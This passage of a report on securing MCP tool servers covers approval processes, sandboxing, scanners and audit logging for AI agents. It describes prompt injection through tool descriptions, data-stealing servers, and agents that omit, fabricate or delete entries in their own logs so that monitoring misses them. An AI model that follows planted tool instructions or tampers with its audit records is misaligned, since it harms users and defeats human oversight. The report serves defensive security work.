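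The protocol's permissiveness shows in practice. The NSA finds that many implementations omit authentication and that many log little or nothing. Errico and colleagues cite a scan that found more than 1,800 servers on the public internet with no authentication.

Still, every host works under the same specification, and more than a third of the open-source ones have an approval gate, so the specification alone can't explain why the others lack one. Stricter rules also take a long time to have an effect. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) described the June 2025 version of the specification as more widely implemented than its successor. In August 2026, the census of the official registry still found servers that forwarded their callers' tokens, 14 months after the ban. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, argues that servers built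 in the protocol's first year probably carry assumptions the specification has since dropped. A protocol also can't make a company keep an inventory or rehearse its response to an incident.

### Developers can add servers without triggering a review

Most companies review software when something prompts them to, such as a purchase, a supplier contract or a new integration project. None of these happens when a developer adds a free tool server to a configuration file, so procurement and security receive no request to review it.

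According to Errico and colleagues, engineers who wanted to connect two systems used to read the interface's documentation, consider its security and write a connector with suitable safeguards. With MCP, a product manager can connect an agent to the data warehouse, issue tracker, email and customer support system without involving an engineer. Errico and colleagues describe what can happen but don't count how often it does. The best supporting figure is the large share of companies that had discovered unknown agents, but it covers agents rather than MCP servers.

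The protocol's early design probably made this worse. An administrator who has to register each new host by hand at least finds out about it and has a chance to ask questions. Automatic registration removed that step, though the operator of an authorisation server could still set its own registration policy.

According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the updated specification calls for explicit consent before a host installs or runs a local server. But the person who consents is usually the one who wanted the server. Cross App Access, another change Auth0 describes, is more relevant here because it moves authorisation from the individual to the organisation.

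Two facts suggest that this explanation is incomplete. First, developers have long been able to add an open-source library with one command, and some companies manage to control that. Second, teams often protect servers poorly even when everyone knows about them. Chen and colleagues found that tool registration and permission configuration had become part of their participants' standard workflows, so the teams knew about these servers. Most of the teams still had only two levels of permission, and monitoring was weak.

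### Several teams share the work

Securing a tool server takes several teams. If a server turns out to be malicious, developers have to remove it from their machines, whoever runs identity management has to revoke its tokens, and the platform team may have to block its address. This work can easily stall if nobody has the authority to make all the teams act.

The technical arrangement encourages this division. A typical deployment involves a user, a host and one or more servers. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the authorisation relationships between them may cross organisational boundaries. Chen and colleagues found that security measures varied between departments as well as industries, as one would expect if each department managed its own security.

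However, there is little direct evidence for this. Surveyed leaders named different teams as being in charge, but they work at different companies, and hardly any said that responsibility was shared with no primary owner. Some may have named an owner who doesn't know about the responsibility. Nobody has compared companies that have one clear owner with companies that don't. Causation could also run the other way, since companies often don't decide who owns a technology until it becomes important to them.

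### Reviewers lack basic means

To do a good job, a reviewer needs something stable to review and a way to check it. Tool definitions have no version number, so a reviewer has to keep a copy to notice a change. Servers should announce changes to their tools, but only to hosts that have subscribed.

Established security methods also fit agents badly. Errico and colleagues point out that code review and static analysis assume the source code determines what a program does, which isn't true of an agent's tool calls. They add that the main standards for managing AI risk, including one from the US standards institute NIST, contain no specific controls for this behavior.

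Practitioners report similar problems. Besides the lack of diagnostic tools, Chen and colleagues found no industry guidelines on security measures for MCP in their interviews. One developer said a bug in the MCP library itself was troublesome because the team had to report it and wait for the maintainers. These complaints mostly concern repairs, though, and a team with excellent diagnostic tools might still never review a server.

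A lack of guidance and tools is a weaker excuse now than it was in 2025. The NSA published detailed recommendations in May 2026. The specification for Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* includes functions to compare tool schemas against an approved baseline, provide a feed of known vulnerabilities and support audits. Some of the most useful steps never required special tools. A team can list its servers in a spreadsheet and pin their versions by typing a few characters.

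### Review costs time now, and others share the benefit

A tool server saves its users time almost at once. In Chen and colleagues' interviews, 80 per cent of participants said MCP made them significantly more efficient, and 60 per cent reported lower monthly costs. Security work uses some of that time. In discussions with Model Context Protocol (2026), implementers said authorisation took more of their integration time than anything else. The benefit of security work is that incidents don't happen, and other people share that benefit. The victims of `postmark-mcp`, for example, included everyone whose details appeared in a stolen email.

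A hypothetical example shows how this can discourage a sensible team. Suppose that reviewing a server takes four hours, plus one hour a month to check for changes, or 16 hours in the first year. Suppose also that 1 in 200 such servers causes a serious incident each year, that review prevents half of these incidents, and that each incident would take up 400 hours of the team's time. The expected saving is 400 × 0.0025, or one hour, so the team would spend 15 more hours on the review than it could expect to save.

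If an incident would also take up 10,000 hours of customers' time, the review has an expected saving of 26 hours for everyone combined, so it is worth doing overall, but not for the team that has to do it. If 20 teams in one company use the same server and share one review, the company spends 16 hours on the review and saves an expected 20. This may be why 70 per cent of the participants wanted a central place to register tools, although they also hoped to avoid building the same tool twice.

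The real numbers could be very different. If a team lost 10,000 hours to a compromised server, which is conceivable when malware steals every credential on a developer's machine, review would save the team more time than it takes, even without any help from customers. Nobody knows how often incidents occur, so teams have to guess whether review is worthwhile.

The financial technology companies in Chen and colleagues' study are some evidence that incentives matter. To comply with data privacy rules, they avoid external connections altogether and so give up much of what MCP offers. They accept this loss when regulation makes somebody in the company answer for the risk. But this evidence comes from nine people, and avoiding outside servers is not the same as reviewing them well.

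Such incentives apply to nearly all security work, so they don't explain why a company would secure tool servers less carefully than open-source libraries, unless reviewing tool servers costs more or the benefit is harder to see.

### The case for light process in pilots

A defender of current practice could argue that the lag needs little explanation. Companies adopt most technologies before the controls exist, and the NSA itself compares MCP with early web protocols. Many companies are still planning or piloting. Fully reviewing a server that the team may abandon next week is mostly wasted effort, and a team that has never used a tool server is poorly placed to write rules for one. One of Chen and colleagues' participants attributed occasional failures to the system being new, and another compared the protocol's compatibility problems to those of early USB-C.

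This argument holds for some pilots. If a developer tries a server in a container, with made-up data, a throwaway account and a fixed end date, little can go wrong and a short checklist is enough.

A small pilot is still a risk if it isn't isolated. A production credential is the clearest sign that a pilot isn't isolated. A stolen token gives the same access whether one person or a thousand were using the server. A local server on an ordinary work laptop poses a similar risk, as the copied Oura server showed. The developers who installed it probably considered it a harmless experiment.

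Pilots also tend to grow. The NSA gives the example of a trivial weather server that a team deploys without restrictions and later repurposes to handle sensitive data about users at a location. Kearns (2026) argues in *MCP in production* that operational questions are easier to settle early, because a server becomes harder to change once other teams build on it. A light process therefore needs a rule for when it ends, such as when the pilot gets its first production credential, its first real customer record or its second team.

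Security controls may well have followed adoption historically, but that doesn't justify any particular company's delay. If the same pattern holds for MCP, companies that have used it for longer should have better controls. No survey has yet followed the same companies over time, and none of the surveys of MCP users asked which credentials they used in their pilots.

### Which explanations hold up

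The best-supported explanations are the protocol's permissiveness and the ease of adding servers, but each accounts for only part of the gap. The specification and the code of open-source hosts show fairly directly why approval gates and audit logs are often missing. Configuration files and discoveries of unknown agents show how a server can go unreviewed, but not what share of servers do.

There is real evidence that security processes lag because teams lack the means to diagnose faults, and weaker evidence that they lack the means for review. This explanation is becoming less persuasive as tools and guidance appear. Divided ownership and poor incentives are plausible explanations too. They would account for companies neglecting easy steps such as keeping an inventory, which neither the protocol nor a shortage of tools can explain, but so far the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

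Another opinion survey would do little to separate these causes, because respondents who have never seen a review request can't say why none arrived. A company's own records would be more useful, since an investigator could use them to find out when somebody connected each server in use, which credentials it held, whether a reviewer heard about it and what happened next.

| If this is the main cause | The records should show |
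|---|---|
| Permissive protocol | Controls are missing where the host or server lacks them, and appear when an update adds them |
| Easy installation | Most unreviewed servers never reached a reviewer |
| Divided ownership | Requests waited between teams, or each team thought another had approved the server |
| Lack of means | Reviewers had time and tried, but could not tell what a server did or whether it had changed |
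| Poor incentives | Reviewers could have done the work, but did it only when a regulator or customer asked |
| Early stage | Controls arrived before production data did |

The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification also creates a natural experiment, because it tightened the rules on authorisation but left approval and audit logging as recommendations. If the specification is the main obstacle to better security, software that adopts the new version should improve on authorisation and barely change on the other two. If all three improve at about the same pace, the better explanation is that people using MCP are learning regardless of what the specification requires.

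## Mature practice before a tool server is used

Teams no longer have to invent their own approval process for tool servers. Since November 2025, government agencies and industry groups have published several documents on the subject, and these documents agree on most of the steps.

### The guidance and its status

- The NSA's information sheet, version 1.0 from May 2026, deals specifically with MCP. It addresses both the developers who build servers and the organisations that use them.
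- ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the joint guidance from six agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre. It covers agents in general. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April.
- Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is a white paper from an industry group. The group's board approved it on 8 January, but the document still has the status "Draft". OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) announced its release later that month.
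- OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, has two relevant projects. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) came out in November 2025. OWASP's list of the ten main MCP risks is still a beta, in the third of five planned phases.

None of this advice is binding. All the documents except the unfinished top ten predate the July 2026 revision of the protocol, which affects some of their remarks on authorisation but has little effect on their recommendations on review.

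The sources agree that a server should come from a known source, have as little access as possible and run in isolation. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* reduces the OWASP guide to three principles: understand what a server is allowed to do, restrict and validate its behaviour, and keep monitoring it. Much of this is ordinary security work. In its summary table of 34 threats, the Coalition for Secure AI classes 19 as conventional and only seven as specific to MCP.

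The clearest disagreement is about what agents should be used for. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The NSA signed that advice, but its own information sheet explains how to handle private data with MCP, including health and financial records. A software team that followed the joint guidance literally could hardly let an agent read its private source code. Most teams will find the NSA's information sheet more usable, but the stricter advice is a good reason to keep agents away from production databases for now.

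The NSA also prefers local servers for private data, whereas GitHub recommends its remote server because the credentials are short-lived. A local server keeps data off another company's machines, but it usually runs with all the access of the developer who started it. The NSA's preference therefore makes most sense when combined with its advice on sandboxing.

### Inventory, owner and risk tier

An invented example illustrates the rest of the process. A ten-person software team has no security staff. One developer wants to connect everyone's coding assistant to `repo-server`, a local tool server that reads code and issues from the team's private repositories. Customers can file issues in one of these repositories.

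The team first checks its inventory for a server that already does the job. The NSA recommends keeping a list of all deployed agents and tools with their versions. The team adds the new request to this list before anyone installs anything, so that it has a record of refusals too. Without that record, another developer may ask for the same server three months later and get a different answer.

Next, the server needs a named owner. ASD's ACSC recommends that policies define who is accountable for an agentic system and who owns its risks. In a small team, the owner can be the developer who asked for the server, since that person has the strongest interest in keeping it working. The same developer also has the strongest interest in getting the server approved, so a colleague should decide whether to approve it.

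The owner then proposes a risk tier, which determines how much review the server gets. The joint guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easily someone could reverse them. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. A simple version of the two combined might look like this:

| Tier | Typical use | Review |
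|---|---|---|
| Low | Public data, no credentials | Publisher, version and tool definitions |
| Medium | Private data, or changes that are easy to undo | The same, plus code, token and sandbox |
| High | Production systems, secrets, or changes that are hard to undo | Full audit, and a person approves each consequential call |

The risk tier applies to a particular use of the server. `repo-server` would be low-risk with public repositories, but here it is at least medium-risk because it gives the model private code and text from customers in the same session.

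A tool that looks harmless can still belong in a high tier. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The reviewer therefore has to ask what else the agent can reach, including through other servers in the same session.

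### Reviewing the code and the tool definitions

The review begins with the publisher. ASD's ACSC warns of "squatting", in which attackers publish tools under legitimate or similar names. The best check, as with `postmark-mcp`, is to follow a link from the service's own documentation to the package. The NSA adds that many popular servers are no longer actively maintained, so the reviewer should also check that this one is.

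For a medium-risk server, a developer then reads the code that handles credentials, runs commands and makes network requests. They should read the package the team will install, because the copied Oura server had clean source code and malware in the release archive.

The tool definitions need a separate reading, since the model will act on them. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, propose an extended bill of materials for tool servers, which records what each tool can do as well as which components it contains. Their categories translate into questions that a reviewer can answer in a few minutes:

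- Does a description give orders, such as always sending a result to a certain address?
- Can the model enter any value it likes for a recipient, a web address or another sensitive parameter?
- Does the server check those values itself, or does it trust the model to choose well?
- Which tools bring in outside text, and which can send data out?

The reviewer should read the whole schema because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, an attacker can also hide a parameter or a malicious default value there. Persuasive wording is another warning sign because, according to the joint guidance, models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

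These questions find many problems but not all. Hao and Tan tested automatic checks of this kind on servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency, using their own benchmark. The checks reached an F1 score of 0.727, where 1 would mean that they found every problem and raised no false alarms. If the two kinds of error were equally common, about a quarter of the alerts would be wrong and the checks would miss about a quarter of the problems. Servers outside the benchmark may well be harder to check. The checks also can't establish that an agent will pass text from one tool into another. Establishing that requires a record of a real or simulated session.

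### What scanners can and cannot settle

A scanner alone is an unreliable way for a team without security staff to decide whether to use a tool server. In the registry census, most command injection alerts were false, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggests that adding more scanners doesn't solve the problem. It compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 agent skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. The first, VirusTotal, combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. The second looks for suspicious patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to help judge whether a skill's instructions and permissions are risky.

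At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills, or 53 per cent. Of these, 82 per cent were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. No two scanners shared more than 10.4 per cent of their combined alerts.

That last figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills and the pattern scanner under 7 per cent, so their overlap could not have exceeded about 13 per cent even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill the pattern scanner did. It flagged 79 per cent of them. The comparison between VirusTotal and the pattern scanner is more informative because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434. They both flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

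The registry's automated review, which takes the scanners' results into account, classed 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14. Fifty had no alert from any scanner. The practical consequences for a team that applies a fixed rule are unattractive:

| Rule | Skills stopped | Of the 206 classed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a skill if any scanner flags it | 35,600 | 156 |
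| Stop a skill only if all three flag it | 468 | 14 at most |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners examine different things and that a registry needs all of them. This is plausible, since antivirus engines examine files while SkillSpector mostly examines instructions. But several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, and this conclusion reflects better on the company's scanner than the alternative, that it missed 192 of 206 cases. Readers can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because a language model assigned the verdicts and the human checks of the skills are unpublished. The study also covers skills rather than tool servers, though both can combine code with text that a model follows.

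For the ten-person team, a malware scan of the package takes little effort and is worth doing. The team should look closer if the scan raises an alert, but should not treat a scan without alerts as approval.

### Pinning and narrow credentials

Once the reviewer approves the tool server, the team pins the version the reviewer read. For `repo-server`, this means recording an exact version number, a lockfile for its dependencies and a digest of the package. A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the file is altered. The joint guidance recommends an allow list of approved tools and versions, so approving `repo-server` without specifying a version would not be enough.

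Some catalogues do part of this work. Docker ties each server it builds for its MCP catalogue to a specific source commit, and uses AI agents to review incoming changes. The team can therefore identify the code it is running, but it still has to decide whether that code should have access to its repositories.

The server's token should cover only the approved use. In the example, the token can only read code and issues in two named repositories. ASD's ACSC also recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. A small team may not be able to issue a new token for every task, but most services let the team set an expiry date for a token.

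Of all these steps, narrow credentials probably give the most protection for the effort. They help even if the reviewer misses a problem, or if the server is genuine but the model follows a stranger's instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI warns against building overly permissive tools and relying on the model to use them safely.

### What sandboxing stops

A local server can read other files on the laptop even if its token is narrow. The NSA recommends running each tool in a sandbox, with access only to the resources it needs, and sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only certain addresses.

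In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a sandbox for MCP servers. Each server has a manifest file that lists the general kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific permissions, such as access to one folder and one web address. The server then runs in a Docker container that blocks all other access. The server's code doesn't have to change.

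The researchers first tested a server they had written to steal an SSH key, a file that gives access to other machines. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key at all.

They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The sandbox stopped the attacks in eight cases, failed in five, and stopped only some of the several attacks combined in the remaining server. One of the eight was a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address, which the container blocked.

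The failures all either stayed within the server's legitimate permissions or acted only on the model. One involved a time server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. The time server itself did nothing forbidden. A sandbox would not have stopped `postmark-mcp` either, because it sent the hidden copies through the same email service as the genuine messages.

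Real users may get worse results. For most of the test servers, the researchers wrote the manifests by hand while testing, and a tester approved the permissions. A developer in a hurry might allow access to the whole home directory. Among 296 popular servers, 83 per cent needed outgoing network access, 80 per cent needed environment variables, where developers often keep keys, and 74 per cent needed to read files. A server with unrestricted access to all three could read a developer's keys and files and send them anywhere, so the permissions have to specify which folders, variables and addresses it can use.

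Installation also seems to leave a gap, because the container downloads and installs the server's package before it restricts the network. A malicious installation script might be able to send out whatever the container can already read. Installing the package in advance, in a container with no private files, would avoid this.

Sandboxes add too little delay to justify going without one. In the tests, sandboxing added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to server startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each later operation.

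Writing the manifests takes more effort, though a language model can help. Bühler and colleagues sent automatically generated manifests to 96 projects and report that the servers' developers judged 80.9 per cent correct. However, 74 per cent of the projects never replied, and the 80.9 per cent figure appears to come from 17 acceptances and four rejections. Their comparison with 48 handwritten manifests is better evidence. The generated manifests were identical in 28 cases, and most of the errors in the others were missing permissions. A missing permission is safer than an unnecessary one, which goes unnoticed, because it makes the server fail visibly.

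### The approval record

The team now adds `repo-server` to its allow list. The NSA suggests running an internal registry of approved servers, and in a larger company the host applications can refuse any server that isn't in it. Without such enforcement, the allow list works only if developers choose to check it.

Each entry needs a record of what exactly the team approved. This one is illustrative, like the rest of the example:

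| Field | Entry | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Version digest | `repo-server` 2.3.1, digest `9f2c…` | Any new version, or a different digest for the same version |
| Hash of tool definitions | Four tools, hash `41ab…` | A new tool, or any change to a name, description or parameter |
| Endpoint host | `git.example.com` | A new or different address |
| Scopes | Read code and issues in two repositories | Any added permission or repository |
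| Owner | The developer who requested it | The owner leaves or changes team |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, 90 days after approval | The date arrives |

To produce the second hash, the team asks the server for its list of tools, sorts the list by name and hashes the result. Sorting prevents a false alarm when the server returns the same tools in a different order. The team should also keep the tool definitions, because a hash shows that something changed but not what.

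A new review can be short. If version 2.3.2 fixes a bug in one file, the reviewer reads that change and updates the record. If an update adds a tool that can delete branches, the reviewer should reconsider the tier. If an update only removes a tool or a permission, the reviewer just updates the record.

A remote server has no digest for the team to check, so the hash of the tool definitions matters more. But the operator can change what a tool does without changing its definition, so the team is trusting the operator as well as the server. This is a reason to use a narrower token and an earlier expiry date.

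The expiry date covers whatever the triggers miss. The joint guidance recommends that organisations verify approved tools "regularly", but neither it nor the NSA's sheet sets an interval. The 90 days here are arbitrary, but it matters that an approval ends unless somebody renews it, because the team then gradually disconnects servers that nobody uses.

### When the approved file stays the same

A server can still match its record even though it now does something else. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) explains that an approval usually covers one file or command, but running it also involves other files. If someone changes one of those after the approval, a check of the approved file will find nothing wrong.

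Suppose the team's configuration starts `repo-server` with this command:

`./tools/start-repo-server.sh`

The script contains the version number and the server's address, so a developer who edits it can change both without changing the configuration file that the team approved.

Hossen measured how often this kind of change occurs in 20 public repositories by examining files that control deployments, releases and similar tasks. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file that the approved task reads. In 296 of those, or 54.6 per cent, the approved file didn't change. These changes all came from ordinary development, not attacks.

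Hossen chose repositories in which the approved file relies on others, and one repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, so the percentage should not be read as a rate for software in general. The uncertainty interval runs from about 36 to 71 per cent, and none of the cases involved approval of a tool server. Still, the mechanism is the same wherever a configuration file starts a script.

The code editor Cursor asked users to approve a tool server's configuration entry, but accepted later changes to that entry without asking again. An attacker who could edit the configuration file could therefore replace an approved command with another. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 and published an advisory in August 2025.

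A team can cover more files in its approval, but it will have to approve more often. Applied to Hossen's 5,251 commits, the options compare as follows:

| What the approval covers | New approvals needed | Relevant changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| The approved file only | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the task reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 0 |

The middle option is clearly best for an approval that has to last, provided that the team knows which files to include. Hossen asked two coding agents to identify those files. Their records covered all the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs. But in two runs, an agent approving a cloud deployment left out all 42 files that described what to deploy. Both records looked correct and contained a valid digest, so a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

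The simple solution for the ten-person team is to keep everything that starts `repo-server` in one folder, including the script, lockfile and container settings, and add a digest of the whole folder to the approval record. Someone should check that the script reads nothing outside the folder. In two of Hossen's three multi-file test cases, one important file was somewhere else.

### Approval prompts that nobody reads

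Calls to an approved server may still need approval. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of "consent fatigue", in which users approve prompts by reflex and undermine the protection. It gives no measured rate, so it is unclear how much protection a typical team loses.

If an agent makes 150 calls a day and a developer spends ten seconds on each approval prompt, the prompts take 25 minutes a day. Few people will read the hundredth request to open a file as carefully as the first. If only five of those calls change anything outside the laptop, and only those five need approval, the prompts take less than a minute.

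The joint guidance recommends, roughly, that people approve actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. In the example, the approval record already permits `repo-server` to read two repositories, so asking again for each file would add little.

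Even someone who reads an approval prompt carefully can approve the wrong change. Hossen cites reports of coding agents whose prompts named a file in the project, while a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, redirected the change to a different file. An approval gate should therefore show which file will actually change.

A team can test how carefully its members check approval requests. Every few weeks, someone could trigger a harmless but obviously wrong request, such as one to post a test file to an unknown address, and count how many colleagues approve it. With ten people the result won't be precise, but if seven click "allow", the team should stop counting the approval prompt as a serious control.

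### A version for ten people

Some of the official advice is out of reach for a team like this. The joint guidance includes cryptographic identities for every agent, several agents that check each other's decisions, and regular exercises in which specialists attack the system. A small team can leave these out and keep a simpler form of the basic steps:

| Step | Large organisation | Ten-person team |
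|---|---|---|
| Inventory and allow list | Internal registry that hosts enforce | One shared folder in a repository |
| Decision | Security reviewer | A colleague approves the pull request that adds the server |
| Review | Full code audit | Publisher, malware scan, tool definitions and the riskiest code |
| Credentials | A new token for each task | A read-only token for named repositories |
| Sandbox | Centrally managed containers and a filtering proxy | A container with one folder and one allowed address |
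| Expiry | Automatic disconnection | A token that expires on the same day as the approval |

Using a pull request for the decision gives the team a dated record of who approved what, without new software. Setting the token to expire when the approval does avoids relying on anyone's memory. If the owner forgets to renew the approval, the server stops working and someone will soon report the problem.

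Reviews are manageable if the team has few servers. A team with five servers that spends 90 minutes on each initial review and 30 minutes on each of three renewals would need 15 hours in the first year, plus time to review any changes in between. With 30 servers it would need 90 hours, and the reviews would probably become a formality. The easiest control for a small team is therefore to approve fewer servers, especially when a function built into the host or an existing server would do.

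A team that can't manage even this much should at least pin the server's version, narrow the token's permissions and run the server in a container. These measures limit the damage even when nobody is paying attention, whereas a malware scan or code review helps only if it catches the problem before the server is used.

Finally, the team should test the process once. FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist*, a vendor's summary of OWASP's minimum requirements for servers, describes a good test, which is to change one character in a tool's description and see whether the system refuses to load the tool. The ten-person team can run this test on a copy of `repo-server` in a few minutes. If the changed tool loads without a warning, the hash in the approval record does not yet protect the team against such changes.

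## Mature practice in operation: monitoring and incident response

Once the ten-person team starts using `repo-server`, it needs a record of what the server does. The approval record lists what the team allowed, but not which private files an agent read on a given day.

### What an audit log should record

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. Errico and colleagues would also keep the user's original request and a session identifier. For one call to `repo-server`, a usable entry might look like this:

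| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time and trace | 11 January 2027, 14:02:11, trace `t-5519` | Which other calls belonged to the same task |
| User | `dev-04` | Whose request started the task |
| Agent | Coding assistant 5.1 on laptop 7 | Which program and machine made the call |
| Server | `repo-server` 2.3.1, digest `9f2c…` | Which code answered |
| Definitions | Hash `41ab…` | Whether the model saw the approved tool definitions |
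| Tool and parameters | `read_issue`, repository `billing`, issue 88 | What the agent asked for |
| Credential | Token 12, read-only | What else the server could have reached |
| Permission | Approval record, no prompt | Whether a person allowed this call |
| Result | Success, hash `c07e…` | Whether the text matches the original issue |

The trace identifier is easy to leave out and hard to replace. Without it, an investigator might see that an agent read issue 88 and that an agent opened a pull request 40 seconds later, but couldn't tell whether both actions belonged to the same task. The trace should also cover the host's built-in functions.

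The user field is only useful if each developer has a separate credential. Errico and colleagues point out that with one shared token, every action appears under the same identity, and replacing the token means updating everyone's configuration.

Log entries should come from the messages between host and server. The agent's own account is less reliable because, as Hao and Tan note, it can omit or rename the tools that the agent called. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy that runs as a separate process between host and server and logs each call. The proxy distinguishes successful calls from tool errors, calls that the server rejected before running them, and calls during which the server crashed. It records a crashed call as executed, which is the safer assumption because the server may have completed an action, such as deleting a branch, before it crashed.

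### Protecting the log

An agent with no hostile goal can still tamper with a log on the same laptop. It might follow a planted instruction to delete entries, or remove the logging proxy from the configuration to fix a slow start-up. Each entry should therefore go straight to another machine, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The team should also get an alert when a laptop in use stops sending entries.

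The tool server shouldn't be able to write entries either. The proxy in *Epistemic Guard* removes its signing keys from the environment before it starts the server, so a compromised server can't forge a signed record.

Many designs add a hash chain to the log, in which each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the rest of the chain. Someone with full control of the log could recompute every hash, so *aiAuthZ* (2026) lets the operator copy the latest hash to storage outside the system.

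A hash chain protects only the entries recorded in it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails with permission. In the other, it sends the same two emails and a third without permission, which it leaves out of its log. Both histories produce the same log with the same valid hashes, so no check of that log alone can tell them apart. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's host kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the host detected all 28.

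*Mandato* (2026), which proposes controlling agents through signed permissions, claims that an auditor can verify that its log is complete by using the log and its timestamped checkpoints. Zhao's argument implies that this is true only if every call must pass through the system and nobody can make the system skip an entry.

The team therefore needs a second record that neither the agent nor the logging proxy writes. For `repo-server`, this could be the code host's access log, if the team's subscription includes one, or the log of the proxy that filters outgoing traffic. By comparing the two records, the team can find actions missing from the audit log and entries for actions that never happened.

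### The privacy cost of recording parameters

Parameters and results can contain customers' names, passwords and private source code, so a complete log is worth stealing. Errico and colleagues suggest replacing personal data and secrets with a note of their type and location. *Mandato* stores hashes of sensitive values, so the team can later check whether a suspected value was logged without storing the value itself. A plain hash protects values such as phone numbers poorly, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results, so the team should mix in a secret random value before hashing.

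*aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain remains verifiable.

Removing content also makes attacks harder to detect. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked agent sessions, then tested them on tasks not included in the training data. The detectors were compared by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A detector that used only tool names, hashed parameters and response lengths scored 0.64, while one that used the text of parameters and responses scored 0.917.

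The gap may be smaller in practice. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so the second detector may partly have recognised that model's writing style. On another dataset, a detector that read the text scored only 0.76. Still, the text plausibly helps, because replacing one file path with another barely changes anything else in the record.

A reasonable compromise is to run detection on the full text of calls as they happen, keep that text for a limited period, and keep redacted entries for longer. Thirty days of full text would have been too short for the Asana bug, which went unnoticed for 34 days, so 90 days seems a better starting point.

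### Detections a small team can run

| Event | What the team compares | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| New server | Each laptop's configuration with the inventory | A developer trying something out |
| Changed definition | The hash in the log with the approval record | A corrected typo |
| Unusual destination | Outgoing traffic with the allowed addresses | A provider that moved to a new host |
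| Private read, then outbound write | Calls in the same trace, by who can see the source and the destination | An agent summarising private work for a customer |

New servers and changed tool definitions are the best things to monitor first because an exact comparison is enough to detect them. Someone still has to decide whether a change is harmless.

Theft through a private read followed by an outbound write is much harder to detect. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, explains that each operation looks legitimate and only the pattern reveals the theft. A rule that flagged every such sequence would raise alerts all day, since coding agents constantly read private code and then propose changes to the same private repository. The rule should raise an alert only when more people can see the destination than the source. It would then catch an agent that reads a private repository while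 fixing public issue 214 and then opens a public pull request.

This requires the team to label repositories and addresses by who can see them. The rule would still miss an agent that reads a file in one session and publishes it in another. It could also miss data hidden in a web address or a DNS query, both methods listed in the catalogue.

The team should trigger each alert on purpose every month or so. It can connect a harmless server that isn't in the inventory, change one character in a copied tool definition, and send a request to a test address outside the allow list. To test the last rule, someone can put a made-up phrase in a private file and ask an agent to quote it in a public test repository. If no alert appears within an hour, either the rule or the log behind it is broken.

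### How well models spot attacks in logs

Reading logs is tedious, so a team may want a language model to do it. *Can LLM Infer Risk Information From MCP Server System Logs?* (Fu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called MCP-RiskCue. Ten language models wrote 1,800 artificial server logs. Half implied one of nine risks, such as data theft, and half were harmless lookalikes. The researchers attached these logs to tool results and checked whether the model using the tool issued a warning.

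The most accurate large model, Doubao-1.5, was right in 74 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 73 per cent. A small Llama model reached 83 per cent after training on similar logs. But about half of the test cases were risky, which is far more than in any real log. Applying the models' error rates to 1,000 logs of which ten are risky gives a less encouraging picture:

| Model | Accuracy in the test | Risky logs found, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 |
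|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5 | 74% | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 7 | 281 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 83% | 8 | 140 |
| Grok-4 | 56% | 10 | 914 |

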